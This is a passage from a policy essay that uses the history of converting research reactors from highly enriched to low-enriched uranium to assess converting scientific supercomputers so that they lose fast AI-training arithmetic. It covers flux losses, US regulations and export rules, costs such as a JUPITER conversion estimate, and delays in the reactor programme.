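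NRAD's figures show that this number is only loosely related to the science. The cores before and after conversion both had 60 fuel elements, but excess reactivity at the full power of 250 kilowatts fell by 82 per cent. If the rule referred to excess reactivity, NRAD fell far short of it. Yet such a small reactor uses up little uranium, so the loss may have made little difference to its users. Excess reactivity mainly determines how long a core can run, and a core could keep all of it while delivering fewer neutrons to an experiment.

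### What converted reactors lost

The High Flux Reactor at Petten in the Netherlands provides isotopes for about 20,000 patients a day. Before its conversion, engineers from Argonne and the Dutch operator, NRG, built a computer model of the reactor and checked it against measurements of the HEU core. Hanan, Deen and colleagues (2000), in *Neutronic Feasibility Studies for LEU Conversion of the HFR Petten Reactor*, then compared several designs for the new fuel. The reactor had to run for 28.3 days between refuellings instead of 25.7. A design with 21 fuel plates per assembly fell short, so they continued with 20 plates and a thicker fuel layer in each, which met the target.

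At the same power of 45 megawatts, the LEU fuel gave a flux of slow (thermal) neutrons about 10 per cent lower in the poolside facility where the reactor makes molybdenum-99. The LEU core produced more of its power in the middle and less at the edges. Seven fuel assemblies beside the pool produced 6.8 megawatts with HEU and 6.1 to 6.3 with LEU.

Raising the reactor's power to 50 megawatts would have made up the loss. Putting fresh fuel beside the pool needed no extra power and restored the poolside flux to 99 per cent of the old level, but it reduced the reaction rate in a trap inside the core from 94 to 91 per cent and the flux at a steel experiment from 89 to 85 per cent. The isotope producers would have recovered neutrons partly at the expense of other users.

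The longer cycle also recovered a little. If each refuelling closed the reactor for, say, four days, running 28.3 days at a time would give about 1 per cent more operating days a year.

The Petten reactor first ran entirely on LEU in May 2006. European Nuclear Society's *Petten research reactor converts to using low-enriched fuel* says the redesigned core kept the loss of thermal flux to a minimum. According to NucNet's *NRG Completes Conversion of Petten Research Reactor to LEU*, NRG called the effect on isotope production and research minimal. Earlier calculations gave losses of 1 to 15 per cent, depending on the position and the fuel arrangement, so "minimal" could mean anything in that range.

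South Africa's SAFARI-1 is a better check because its operator compared the predictions with measurements. The calculated loss of thermal flux was 3 to 9 per cent, with the largest losses beside the pool. *Status of Conversion of the South African SAFARI-1 Reactor and 99Mo Production* (Ball, 2010) reports that the measured fluxes agreed with the calculations and that the reactor had run for 15 months on the new fuel without incident. Fuel life was no obstacle, since one of the silicide designs would have used 35 assemblies a year instead of 39.

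It was harder to keep the financial loss marginal. Every design in the economic study raised costs and reduced income from isotopes. The company judged the financial risk too great in 1995, when its isotope business was young, but accepted it in 2001. Whether such a loss counted as marginal therefore depended on the owner's finances.

SAFARI-1 also makes molybdenum-99 by splitting uranium in small targets, and the company began converting the targets separately. The new targets contained 10 per cent less uranium-235, which reduced production capacity by 10 per cent. Together with the lower flux, this could reduce capacity by 13 to 18 per cent in total. The new targets also contained more uranium overall, which caused filtration problems and took up more waste storage. Ball still expected the company to finish the conversion.

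The largest measured loss was at a much smaller reactor. Oregon State University replaced fuel enriched to 70 per cent in 2008, and Keller and Reese (2009), in *Going from HEU to LEU*, reported that thermal flux fell by about 30 per cent. It fell by half in a tube near the centre of the core, by 23 per cent in a rotating sample rack, and by 17 per cent in the pneumatic sample tube. They still concluded that the reactor's research capabilities had not suffered significantly, apart from a four-month shutdown, and expected the new core to last at least 30 years longer.

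Some of the drop at Oregon State came from comparing new fuel with old. At a fixed power, a core with more uranium-235 needs fewer slow neutrons to produce the same number of fissions. The old fuel had lost 14 per cent of its uranium-235 over about 30 years, while the new fuel started with as much as the old fuel originally had. That difference can explain only part of the 30 per cent drop.

Tehan, the director of Rhode Island's 2-megawatt reactor, also reported a significant increase in thermal flux after it switched from 93 to 20 per cent enriched fuel. During the conversion, the operators built a more compact core and surrounded it with beryllium, which reflects neutrons. They could have made the same improvements with HEU, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of the fuel. But it shows that improvements to an old reactor may be large enough to mask the flux lost by changing fuel.

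| Reactor | Enrichment before (%) | Power (MW) | Thermal flux after conversion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petten, Netherlands | 93 | 45 | 1 to 15 per cent lower | Calculated |
| SAFARI-1, South Africa | 90 | 20 | 3 to 9 per cent lower | Calculated, then confirmed by measurement |
| Oregon State, United States | 70 | 1.1 | About 30 per cent lower, up to half in the core | Measured |
| Rhode Island, United States | 93 | 2 | Higher, with a redesigned core | Director's report |

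Poland's MARIA reactor went from 80 to 36 per cent enriched uranium between 1999 and 2003, then to 19.75 per cent by September 2014. Its published flux figures are too rough to show a loss of a few per cent. *MARIA reactor safety improvements and research capacity uprate* (Lipka and Tarchalski, 2017) gives a thermal flux of 3 × 10^14 neutrons per square centimetre per second after conversion, the same as the usual pre-conversion figure. Another presentation, by Lipka, Prokopowicz and colleagues, gives 2.5 × 10^14.

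MARIA's more serious problem was fuel reliability, which the 1980 criteria also covered. Engineers irradiated two test assemblies of the new fuel, checked them for leaks in 2011 and found nothing unusual. Three years later, the measured activity of radioactive caesium released into the water around one of them had risen from 215 to 41,550 becquerels. *First Results of MC Type LTA and Fuel Elements Sipping Tests* (Migdal, 2015) also reports a high reading from a third assembly, and the cause was still unknown. Other reactors have used silicide fuel for years, so MARIA may have had a few faulty assemblies, but the fuel had passed its tests before the fault appeared.

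These accounts all come from operators or from engineers who worked on the conversions, who had reasons to present them as successes. None describes an experiment that users had to give up. It is plausible that there were none where flux losses were below 10 per cent, since a scientist can often compensate by counting neutrons for a little longer. Isotope producers are less able to do this, because their output is proportional to flux and they already run nearly all year.

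### What the strongest reactors plan to lose

The early conversions did not raise reactor power to recover lost flux, but two of the American reactors still waiting to convert plan to do so. The University of Missouri's reactor is due to go from 10 megawatts to 12. If the increase only restores the old flux, the new fuel delivers about a sixth less flux per megawatt. In 2014 BWXT estimated that fuel assemblies for the Missouri reactor would cost 28 per cent more to make, while those for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's reactor would cost 5 per cent less.

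Engineers at Oak Ridge assess the High Flux Isotope Reactor on several things its users need, including cycle length, very slow neutrons for beam experiments, californium-252 production and the fast neutrons that damage test materials. *Reference Axially Graded Low Enriched Uranium Fuel Design for the HFIR* (2024) describes an earlier LEU design that would need 100 megawatts, compared with 85 today. Its effect on thermal flux would vary too much across the reactor to summarise in a single figure. At the start of a cycle, the flux would be 20 per cent higher than now at the edge of the cold source, which slows neutrons before they enter the beams. At the end of a cycle, it would be 9 per cent lower elsewhere in the reflector around the core.

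The Oak Ridge reactor was originally supposed to use the American foil, but since 2019 its engineers have worked mainly on a silicide fuel. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *HFIR High Power HEU Neutronics Analyses* concludes that, to match its present performance with this fuel, the reactor would need to run at 95 megawatts, 12 per cent more than it does now. The laboratory's *HFIR LEU High Density Silicide Dispersion Optimized Design Neutronics Analyses with PHAME* (2025) gives the same power for an improved design. Engineers would have to modify the plant, which the programme's rule was meant to avoid. They have proposed first running a cycle on HEU at the higher power to show that the modified plant is safe.

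Beam users can also make up for lost neutrons with better instruments, which can collect more of the neutrons that leave the core. This does not help experiments inside the core.

### A test for computers

The reactor conditions apply fairly directly to computing. A substitute processor would be qualified once scientists had shown that their programs give correct results on it, and commercially available once a manufacturer sold it in quantity. It would be suitable for a particular laboratory if a machine built with it completed about as many simulations a year as before, without raising cost and energy use beyond a stated margin. Judging by the reactor figures, the margins would be around 10 per cent, meaning at least 90 per cent as many simulations for at most 10 per cent more money and electricity.

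Peak speed cannot serve as the measure, for the same reason that reactivity could not. A better one starts from the programs that the laboratory already runs. For each program, let w be its present share of the machine's time and r its speed on the new machine divided by its speed on the old one. The new machine's output, relative to the old one's, is then

output = 1 / (w₁/r₁ + w₂/r₂ + …)

Suppose two programs each take half of the machine's time, and after conversion one would run 1.5 times as fast and the other at half its current speed. The average speed would be unchanged, but the formula gives 0.75 because the slow program would take up most of the year. An average works better for reactors because their beams all run at once, whereas programs on a computer compete for time. Engineers who studied the conversion of the Grenoble reactor weighted the change in neutrons at each position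 by the days of beam time allotted there.

Choosing which machine to compare against is harder. The best reactors have had roughly the same flux since the mid-1960s, so engineers had a fixed level to match, but computing centres expect each new machine to be much faster than the last. Nearly any new processor would beat the old machine, yet a converted machine could still be far slower than the unconverted one the laboratory would otherwise have bought. Comparing it with that unconverted machine is fairer, and scientists would decide whether to support the programme on that basis.

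### Programs that need 64-bit numbers

Many simulations limited by memory access would pass. On the HPCG benchmark, each of LineShine's LX2 processors does about 28 per cent more work than each of El Capitan's MI300A chips, with half the TPP. LineShine uses between 8 per cent less and 13 per cent more energy than El Capitan for the same work, depending on which power figure for El Capitan is right. Even 13 per cent more is close to the suggested margin.

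Programs that multiply large FP64 matrices are harder to convert. Switching off the matrix units of an H100 would halve its peak FP64 speed. The laboratory could respond as Oak Ridge plans to, by running a bigger machine. Twice as many converted chips would restore the speed and still have only about a quarter of the original TPP. But buying and powering them would exceed any 10 per cent margin on cost, unless the converted chips were much cheaper. These programs need a chip that keeps its FP64 matrix units and loses only the shorter formats. Such a chip is possible in principle, since the matrix units of AMD's MI355X already run FP64 at the same speed as its ordinary units, but chipmakers would have to design it.

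### Programs that tolerate shorter numbers

A scientist can check whether a program needs FP64 by running it in both FP64 and FP32. Weather forecasters run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions, because nobody knows the state of the atmosphere exactly. If switching to FP32 changes the forecast much less than those differences do, the forecast doesn't need FP64.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts switched its main forecasting model to 32 bits in 2021, which cut the computing needed to run it by roughly 40 per cent. The centre used the freed capacity to divide the atmosphere into more layers in its ensemble forecasts. Such a program would comfortably pass the test, because a chip without matrix units still does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at full speed and keeps its full memory bandwidth.

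Conversion would hurt scientists who have learned to use 16-bit arithmetic. Some programs solve a large set of equations roughly in a short format, then use FP64 to correct the answer in a few quick steps. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops on the benchmark for this method in 2025, about nine times its Linpack speed. LineShine ran it less than four times as fast as Linpack. Scientists who had followed the chipmakers' advice and rewritten their programs for AI hardware would lose the most, and those who had not would lose little.

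### Science that trains neural networks

The comparison between reactors and chips fails mainly for scientists who train neural networks. A physicist using a beam line has no reason to care about the reactor's fuel, because a neutron is the same whether it comes from HEU or LEU. But training neural networks requires fast low-precision matrix arithmetic, which converting the chips would remove.

The closest case in the reactor programme is SAFARI-1's molybdenum targets. Molybdenum-99 is a fragment of split uranium, so rearranging the core could not make up for having less uranium-235 in the targets. But a denser target could hold enough uranium-235 at 20 per cent enrichment. An AI researcher can also make up for converted chips by using more of them, but the combined machine then regains the training capability that the conversion was meant to remove.

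The next table estimates how this would affect five models from science and public research. The training totals for AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather, are based on the hardware and training times Google DeepMind reported, assuming the hardware ran at half its peak speed. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, published the total for ESM3, which designs proteins. The totals for Fugaku-LLM and Apertus, an open language model from Swiss public universities, assume six operations per parameter per token. The training times are for sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored, running at half their peak speed. The converted chips support only the FP64 and FP32 number formats, which makes training about 15 times slower.

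| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Sixteen H100s | Sixteen converted H100s | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^21 | 4 days | 2 months | Free |
| GraphCast | 1 × 10^22 | 2 weeks | 7 to 8 months | At the approval threshold |
| Fugaku-LLM | 3 × 10^22 | 6 weeks | Nearly 2 years | Needs approval |
| ESM3 (largest version) | 1 × 10^24 | 4 years | 60 years | Just over the ban |
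| Apertus (70 billion parameters) | 6 × 10^24 | 25 years | Centuries | Banned |

With sixteen converted chips, a research group could train a model like AlphaFold 2 once, but it would struggle to run the many failed attempts that precede a successful one. A small cluster of either kind could not train the largest models, which the draft would ban however scientists trained them.

Counting completed simulations can also undervalue machine learning. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine, while a conventional model needs a large part of a supercomputer. If conversion prevented scientists from training such models, they would have to run more simulations to get the same answers, and the extra runs would count as output under the test.

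### How much of the work is machine learning

The share of time that public supercomputers spend on machine learning is hard to establish, because centres usually report hours by project or field, and one project may simulate for months to produce training data and then train a network in a day. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer gives a rough idea. The Swiss AI Initiative started in late 2023 with a grant of more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps, which has about 10,750 Nvidia GH200 chips and can supply 94 million hours a year. The grant was therefore about 11 per cent of one year's capacity. Other projects on Alps also train networks, so the true share was probably higher. The share must be higher still on machines that governments built mainly for AI, such as Britain's Isambard-AI, and lower at centres that mostly run older simulation programs.

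A laboratory could fail the test even if training took up a much smaller share of its time. If it spends 11 per cent of its time on training and conversion makes that work 15 times slower, the formula gives an output of about 40 per cent of its earlier level, even if every simulation runs as fast as before. To stay above 90 per cent, the laboratory could spend no more than about 0.8 per cent of its time on training.

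Few large centres could convert completely on those terms. A laboratory could instead keep enough accelerators for its training work and convert the rest. If it kept 11 per cent of its H100s and switched off the matrix units in the others, its total TPP would fall by a factor of 4.3, compared with 7.4 for full conversion. This would keep most of the benefit, but somebody would have to monitor the unconverted accelerators.

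### Whether to exempt small-scale training

The alternative is to let scientists train small models without permission. The strongest argument for this is that scientific models can need far less computation than general ones. AlphaFold 2 took about a thousandth of the computation of DeepSeek-V3, and it was trained on protein structures and sequences, so it cannot write a program or plan anything. Banning models like it would greatly set back medicine and biology and do little to slow the development of general AI. An exemption would also help keep scientists' support. The reactor programme needed operators' cooperation and won it partly by promising to protect their work. Many scientists would oppose a regime that made machine-learning research impossible.

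The case against an exemption starts from the hardware, since the sixteen H100s that train a protein model could train a language model the following week, and several exempt groups could work together on a larger run. A small amount of computation also goes further when a group starts from a capable open model, because it can change the model's behaviour or improve its skills with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. MIRI's draft sets a tighter ceiling for such further training, but that ceiling is still more than thirty times the computation AlphaFold 2 took.

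A scientific purpose does not make a model safe. The American executive order on AI of October 2023, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because officials feared that such models could help someone design a pathogen. An exemption for science would instead have loosened the rule for these models. A limit based on size is easier to defend than one based on subject, and inspectors would not have to decide, for example, whether a language model trained on chemistry papers counts as chemistry.

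But any fixed limit on size would weaken over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a language model trained with 10^22 FLOP would perform as well as one that takes about 6 × 10^23 today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, much as the critics of HALEU want to lower the 20 per cent line. This might hinder scientists less than it seems, provided that the same improvements also reduced the computation needed to train protein and weather models.

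## What made reactor operators convert, and who paid

Operators who expected to lose a few per cent of their neutrons had little reason either to refuse low-enriched fuel or to accept it. Conversion made the public safer, but the reactor's owner had to go through a safety analysis and a shutdown, and perhaps pay more for fuel. The US government tried to give operators more reason to convert by ordering its own reactors to do so, attaching conditions to exports, providing free help and offering to take back used fuel.

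### The 1986 rule for American reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American research reactors outside the Department of Energy, including those at universities. Its rule *Limiting the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Domestically Licensed Research and Test Reactors* took effect on 27 March 1986 and required new reactors to use LEU. Owners of existing reactors had to stop ordering HEU once a suitable LEU fuel was available, and to replace the HEU they held if the federal government paid for the replacement.

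The commission allowed the government's share of the cost to include the new fuel, transport in both directions, the safety analysis, guarding the old fuel until it left, and income lost during the shutdown or through more frequent refuelling. Companies could also claim the remaining value of their HEU. The commission waived its own fees and had its staff defend a conversion order if anyone demanded a hearing. Many university operators had written that they could not afford a legal fight with determined opponents, and some pointed to the recent closure of the reactor at the University of California, Los Angeles.

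The commission estimated the total cost to affected owners at $12 million to $16 million. The rule potentially affected 28 facilities, so the average was about $430,000 to $570,000 each, or very roughly $1.3 million to $1.7 million in today's money. The estimate left out the cost of hearings and any loss of scientific capability.

Owners could avoid converting in two ways. The commission could grant an exemption for a "unique purpose", such as research that needed a neutron flux attainable only with HEU. The rule also had no deadline. Each owner had to submit a conversion proposal every year, but if no agency would certify that money was available, the owner could state only that in the proposal. One commissioner, James Asselstine, objected that this was a loophole for the four commercial owners, who would never have to convert if the government did not pay them.

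By 2016 only four of the reactors under the rule still used HEU, and the others had converted or closed. Three of the four, at MIT, the University of Missouri and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had no suitable fuel yet. The fourth, owned by General Electric, could have used an existing fuel, but Asselstine's loophole still applied to it after 30 years. The National Academies found that the Department of Energy had been unable to fund even a discussion of conversion because it was in a legal dispute with the company.

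In 2008 a petitioner asked the NRC to set a date for ending civilian use of HEU, and the commission refused (Federal Register, 2010). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limitations on the use of highly enriched uranium (HEU)* still contained the 1986 terms in July 2026.

### Exports in return for a promise

The NRC could not order foreign owners to convert, but it could refuse them fuel. In October 1992 Congress passed an amendment by Charles Schumer, then a congressman from New York. The text in the Congressional Record's *"Schumer Amendment" to the Energy Policy Act of 1992* (1992) lets the NRC license an export of HEU for a research reactor only if:

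- no fuel or target enriched to less than 20 per cent can be used in that reactor
- the recipient has promised to switch as soon as one can be used
- the US government is actively developing one

The last condition binds the seller. Washington could not collect promises to convert and then abandon the research that would make conversion possible.

Under the amendment, a fuel "can be used" if the American programme has qualified it and if it permits "the large majority" of experiments and isotope production without "a large percentage increase" in the reactor's total operating cost. The 1980 experts had accepted only a marginal loss. A foreign operator who depended on American HEU could therefore have to convert on worse terms than the experts had recommended.

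The law was effective against reactors that burn a lot of fuel. The Petten reactor refuelled about once a month, so its operator could not go long without a supplier. The law gave Washington almost no influence over small reactors with lifetime cores, whose first load of fuel lasts as long as the reactor does. In 1986, 16 of the 28 American facilities under the NRC rule had such cores. The law also could not stop operators from buying HEU elsewhere, and the operators of FRM-II, near Munich, obtained Russian HEU.

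According to *Reactor conversions need time, not more money* (Physics Today, 2016), only two reactors outside the United States, BR2 in Belgium and the high-flux reactor at Grenoble, still ran on American HEU that year. Nobody can say how much of the move away from American HEU was due to the law, because silicide fuel and free American help became available to the same operators. But both remaining reactors were waiting for a denser fuel, as the law allowed.

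### An exception for medicine

Makers of molybdenum-99 used HEU in their targets as well as their reactors, and the 1992 law covered both. They had an unusually strong case for an exception, because the United States had no domestic producer and its doctors used the isotope in tens of thousands of procedures a day.

In August 2005 Congress exempted HEU exports for making medical isotopes in Canada, Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Under the US Code's *Further restrictions on exports* (2010), a producer in those countries could receive HEU if it used it only for isotopes and irradiated it in a reactor that ran on LEU or had agreed to convert. Isotope makers no longer had to promise to change their targets, though reactor owners still had to promise to change their fuel. *Senate Report 111-120* later described the change as a relaxation of the 1992 restriction.

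The exception would end once the Secretary of Energy certified that producers that did not use HEU could meet American demand reliably and at less than 10 per cent extra cost. In January 2009 the National Academy of Sciences found that they could not yet do so.

Congress then passed the American Medical Isotopes Production Act, which became law in January 2013 and banned the exports from January 2020, provided that the isotope supply was sufficient. The ban was postponed when that date arrived (Federal Register, 2020). It took effect after the Secretaries of Energy and Health certified on 20 December 2021 that the supply was sufficient (Department of Energy, 2021).

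An exception for the most sympathetic users lasted 16 years and ended only after the government had helped pay for an alternative. NNSA awarded more than $200 million in agreements that shared the cost of new production with companies, and it set up a program to lease them uranium and take it back, according to World Nuclear News' *Isotope supplies allow USA to stop HEU exports*. Isotope makers at Petten had stopped using HEU targets earlier in 2021.

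### Free help, fitted to each country

The US programme helps operators carry out feasibility studies, prepare the safety analyses their regulators require and buy LEU fuel, according to NNSA's *Research Reactor Conversion*. Argonne's engineers could apply what they learned at one reactor to the next.

Some governments wanted something other than money. Chile agreed to convert only if it could make the new fuel itself, so its partners helped it build a factory, train the staff and qualify the product, which took ten years. Mexico did not want a bilateral deal with Washington, so the IAEA made the arrangements and acted as the intermediary for the fuel. Libya worried because no reactor had run on its new Russian-made fuel before. An outside expert checked quality control at the factory with a Libyan colleague, and an international team installed inspection equipment at the reactor and taught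 local staff to use it.

China had built small reactors at home and in Ghana, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria, each holding about 1 kg of HEU. Converting them required countries to work together. An IAEA study found that the reactors could run on uranium enriched to about 12.5 per cent, and engineers wrote one general safety report that each country could adapt. China and the United States also set up a test facility near Beijing where engineers could measure and adjust each new core before shipping it.

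The National Academies chose these examples as successes, but the overall pace of conversion also suggests that organised help mattered. The programme expanded in 2004 and converted 18 reactors in the next five years. It then converted only nine in six years, because most of the reactors that could use existing fuels had already converted. The last American reactors need a new fuel, and an NNSA official told Physics Today that extra money would not speed up the years of testing it requires. Funding also helps only if the owner accepts it. Russia stopped accepting American funds for converting its own reactors in about 2014, after they had paid for studies of six reactors and led to one conversion.

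### Taking back the used fuel

Used reactor fuel stays dangerously radioactive for centuries, and a country with one small research reactor usually has nowhere to put it permanently. In 1996 the United States began taking back fuel it had supplied abroad, both HEU and LEU, to encourage operators to convert. Wealthier countries paid a fee, and the United States covered the cost for poorer ones. A parallel agreement with Russia and the IAEA sent Soviet-supplied HEU back to Russia, and a third scheme dealt with material that neither covered. The offers had closing dates, which gave operators a reason not to wait.

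| Scheme | Removed by the end of 2014 (kg) | Still planned at that time (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| US-origin HEU | 1,264 | 447 by 2019 |
| Russian-origin HEU | 2,121 | 404 by 2020 |
| Other HEU and plutonium | 1,825 | 1,431 by 2022 |
| Total | 5,210 | 2,282 |

By May 2026 the total had passed 7,350 kg (NNSA, 2026). That is about 2,140 kg more than in 2014, an increase slightly smaller than the amount planned for 2022, although the newer total also includes material that was not moved but whose disposal officials had confirmed.

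The latest removal shows that the weight of uranium removed can be a poor measure of its usefulness in a bomb. In the spring of 2026 American, British and Venezuelan experts took 13.5 kg of uranium from the RV-1 reactor, which had been shut since 1991. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026) reports that its enrichment was just above 20 per cent. By Glaser's figures, a bare critical mass at that enrichment is more than 50 times the amount removed. The shipment formally ended Venezuela's stock of HEU but removed very little that a bomb-maker could have used.

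The United States had collected 56 assemblies of its own fuel from the same reactor in 1998 and 1999. The remaining HEU stayed there for another 27 years, perhaps because Britain had supplied it. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA, EM team up to move spent fuel from Venezuela reactor* (2026) reports that 20 British assemblies were left. Once the politics allowed it, the team removed everything less than six weeks after its first visit. NNSA plans to turn the uranium into HALEU for American reactors.

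Converting a reactor does little for security if its HEU stays on site. The University of Michigan's reactor, the programme's first American demonstration, counts as converted from 1981, when its operators loaded the first LEU, but its used HEU stayed on campus until October 1987. The National Academies found that the programme still counted a reactor as converted after it had loaded a single LEU assembly, and recommended reporting separately whether the HEU had left. They also noted that very few of the reactors that closed did so because of the programme. The programme's total therefore overstates what its inducements achieved.

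### What the programme cost

| Item | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion of all affected NRC-licensed reactors, 1986 estimate | $12 million to $16 million | US government |
| Contribution to European work on dense fuels, mid-2010s | about $4 million a year | US government |
| New isotope production without HEU, to 2021 | more than $200 million | US government, with companies paying a share on top |
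| NNSA office that runs conversion, 2023 | $464 million | US government |
| The same office, 2024 | $496 million | US government |
| The same office, 2025 (requested) | $377 million | US government |

*Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Nikitin, 2024) gives the office's budgets. These also cover removing nuclear material and disposing of surplus plutonium from weapons, so they are an upper limit on what conversion cost in those years.

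Future costs to operators are less certain. In 2016 the National Academies found no credible estimate of what LEU fuel would cost the high-performance reactors, whose operators were extremely concerned about the expense. American university operators are largely protected, because the Department of Energy owns their fuel and lends it to them. Operators elsewhere have carried more of the risk, as the owner of SAFARI-1 did when it accepted lower isotope income.

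Conversion also leaves operators dependent on the US government. *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office, explains that NNSA supplies research reactors in the US and abroad with both HEU and HALEU. It warns that near-term demand for HALEU may exceed supply, mainly because of new power reactors. An operator who gave up HEU in return for a secure supply of LEU therefore has reason to watch the HALEU market.

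### The same levers on scientific computers

The supply of AI chips is at least as concentrated as the supply of HEU was. According to the notes to the treaty text on If Anyone Builds It, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. The draft treaty uses this concentration to encourage countries to join, since members could buy monitored chips and other countries could not.

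A government could copy the 1992 law almost word for word. It would license accelerators for a foreign supercomputing centre only if no converted processor could run most of the centre's programs at a reasonable cost, the centre promised to switch when one could, and the government was paying to develop such a processor.

But a reactor uses up its fuel, so an operator who lost their HEU supplier had to stop within weeks or months. A computing centre that lost its supplier of accelerators could run its existing ones for years, like a reactor with a lifetime core. Export conditions would therefore mostly influence the centre's next purchase, and a Chinese centre could already buy Chinese processors, much as FRM-II turned to Russia for HEU.

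Purchase terms would probably be the most effective way to bring about conversion. Governments pay for most large scientific computers and their replacements. A funder could require in each contract that the new machine use converted processors if suitable ones are on sale, much as the NRC barred owners from ordering more HEU. Every publicly funded machine would then convert within one replacement cycle, without any order to scrap working equipment. Reactors with lifetime cores never bought fuel again, so the NRC needed an order and a budget to convert them.

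Purchase terms would not cover private companies, which own most AI chips, so a government would need a separate rule for them. Laboratories that train neural networks would ask for the equivalent of a "unique purpose" exemption, and those working on medicines would be the hardest to refuse. The isotope exception suggests that a government should tie any such exemption to a test of whether an alternative exists, fund the alternative at once, and expect both to take longer than planned.

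For scientific computing, free help would mean paying programmers to adapt simulation codes. They would start with the shared codes, since one adaptation could serve many users, just as one general safety report served all the small Chinese-built reactors.

Fuel return is the hardest incentive to copy. Operators were glad to be rid of used fuel, whereas the owner of a used accelerator can sell it. A trade-in scheme would therefore have to pay at least the market price. The scheme would also matter more than fuel return did, because a centre could otherwise install converted processors and sell its accelerators to an AI company, and chips can be moved without the shielded casks that used fuel needs. Governments would have to destroy returned accelerators or run them under inspection, whereas returned HEU can be diluted into fuel for other reactors.

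### What converting one supercomputer would cost

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, opened in September 2025 and serves both simulation and AI. It contains nearly 24,000 Nvidia GH200 modules, each combining a general-purpose processor with a GPU about as fast as an H100. The contract to deliver, install and maintain it was worth €273 million, and European and German public funders budgeted about €500 million to buy it and run it for six years.

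The estimates below assume that €200 million of the contract paid for the parts a conversion would replace, and that this hardware loses its value evenly over six years. They also assume that converted processors cost 10 per cent more for the same simulation speed, that 20 programs each need five person-years of adaptation at €100,000 a year, and that replacing the hardware early shuts the machine down for three months.

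| Cost (€ million) | Replacement at the end of its life | Replacement after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Unused value of the old hardware | 0 | 100 |
| Higher price of converted processors | 20 | 20 |
| Adapting programs | 10 | 10 |
| Three months of lost use | 0 | 21 |
| Total | 30 | 151 |

Converting halfway through would cost five times as much, mostly because the centre would discard working hardware. The NRC's 1986 list covered every cost in the table, so a government that followed it would pay the full €151 million. However, the NRC offered compensation for unused fuel only to companies.

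The 10 per cent premium is the weakest assumption. If chipmakers sold no converted processor with FP64 matrix units, a centre that multiplies large matrices would need about twice as many chips. The premium would rise from €20 million to €200 million, not counting the extra electricity, and even a replacement at the end of the machine's life would cost €210 million. These figures also leave out the AI research that JUPITER could no longer do.

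For comparison, an early conversion would remove between 17,500 and 20,700 H100-equivalents, at a cost of roughly €7,000 to €9,000 each. An H100 in a new server cost about $31,000 in 2025. Waiting until 2031 would cost less, but the accelerators would stay in use until then.

### What an owner would gain by refusing

A reactor operator who kept HEU got a few per cent more neutrons and avoided some disruption. HEU brought in no other income, so a government that paid for conversion covered most of what the operator would lose by converting.

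An accelerator can earn money from anyone who needs computation. At $2 an hour, a typical rental price for an H100 in 2025, JUPITER's GPUs would bring in about $420 million over a year of full use. The €151 million of compensation is worth less than five months of that revenue. A cap on new chips would probably raise the rental price, so each laboratory that converted would make refusal more profitable for the rest. Jülich could not simply rent the machine out, because its funders bought it for research, but they could decide to use it differently.

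A government might also refuse because it wanted the capability itself. Running at half speed in 8-bit arithmetic, JUPITER's GPUs would need about 12 hours to reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold of MIRI's ban. Neither cutting off the supply of new chips nor offering to pay for conversion would stop that run, so someone would have to notice it within those 12 hours.

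## Why the last reactors took decades

By 2009 most operators who could convert with an existing fuel had done so. The remaining reactors needed a fuel that nobody had finished developing, or belonged to governments that saw little reason to change. U.S. officials still expected to finish the conversions within nine years.

### The end date that kept moving

According to the National Academies, officials planned in 2009 to qualify the uranium-molybdenum foil by 2011 and finish every conversion by 2018. In 2015 they expected to qualify the foil in 2022 and finish in 2035. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which interviewed NNSA officials, reported that the high-performance reactors had originally been due to convert by 2013. The Center still gave 2035 as the end date in 2021, and that seems to be the latest date anyone has published.

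| Year of forecast | Foil ready for use | All conversions finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2011 | 2018 |
| 2015 | 2022 | 2035 |
| 2021 | 2024 | 2035 |
| 2024 | Tests end in about 2028, then regulators review the results | – |

In 2009 the foil was supposedly two years away. In 2024 it was at least five years away.

The recent pace also makes 2035 look unlikely. The James Martin Center lists 92 conversions and closures up to the end of 2014, and NNSA announced the 111th in December 2025. That is 19 in 11 years, or fewer than two a year, whereas the programme's projection assumed that the earlier rate of four or five a year would continue. Officials had 200 reactors on their list in 2014, so the remaining 89 would take about 50 years at the recent pace. This estimate is crude because one new fuel could allow several reactors to convert at once.

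One cause of the delay was that the programme's list of reactors grew from 129 in 2009 to 200 in 2014, partly because it added reactors that do defence work. The failed fuel tests and manufacturing problems also added years of delay, and the Academies thought that poor management had probably made this worse. Fuel designers chose the foil without involving the company that would have to make it, and by then they were too far behind schedule to look for an alloy that was easier to manufacture.

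The Academies also criticised the programme's reviews of its own work. The only technical review they knew of covered fuel development, and its members had close ties to the people they were reviewing. European fuel developers invited American experts onto their review panels, but the Academies knew of no Europeans on the American panels. A separate advisory group, which first met in 2013, considered the long timetable the programme's biggest risk because nobody could guarantee funding through several successive administrations.

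### What the total of 111 includes

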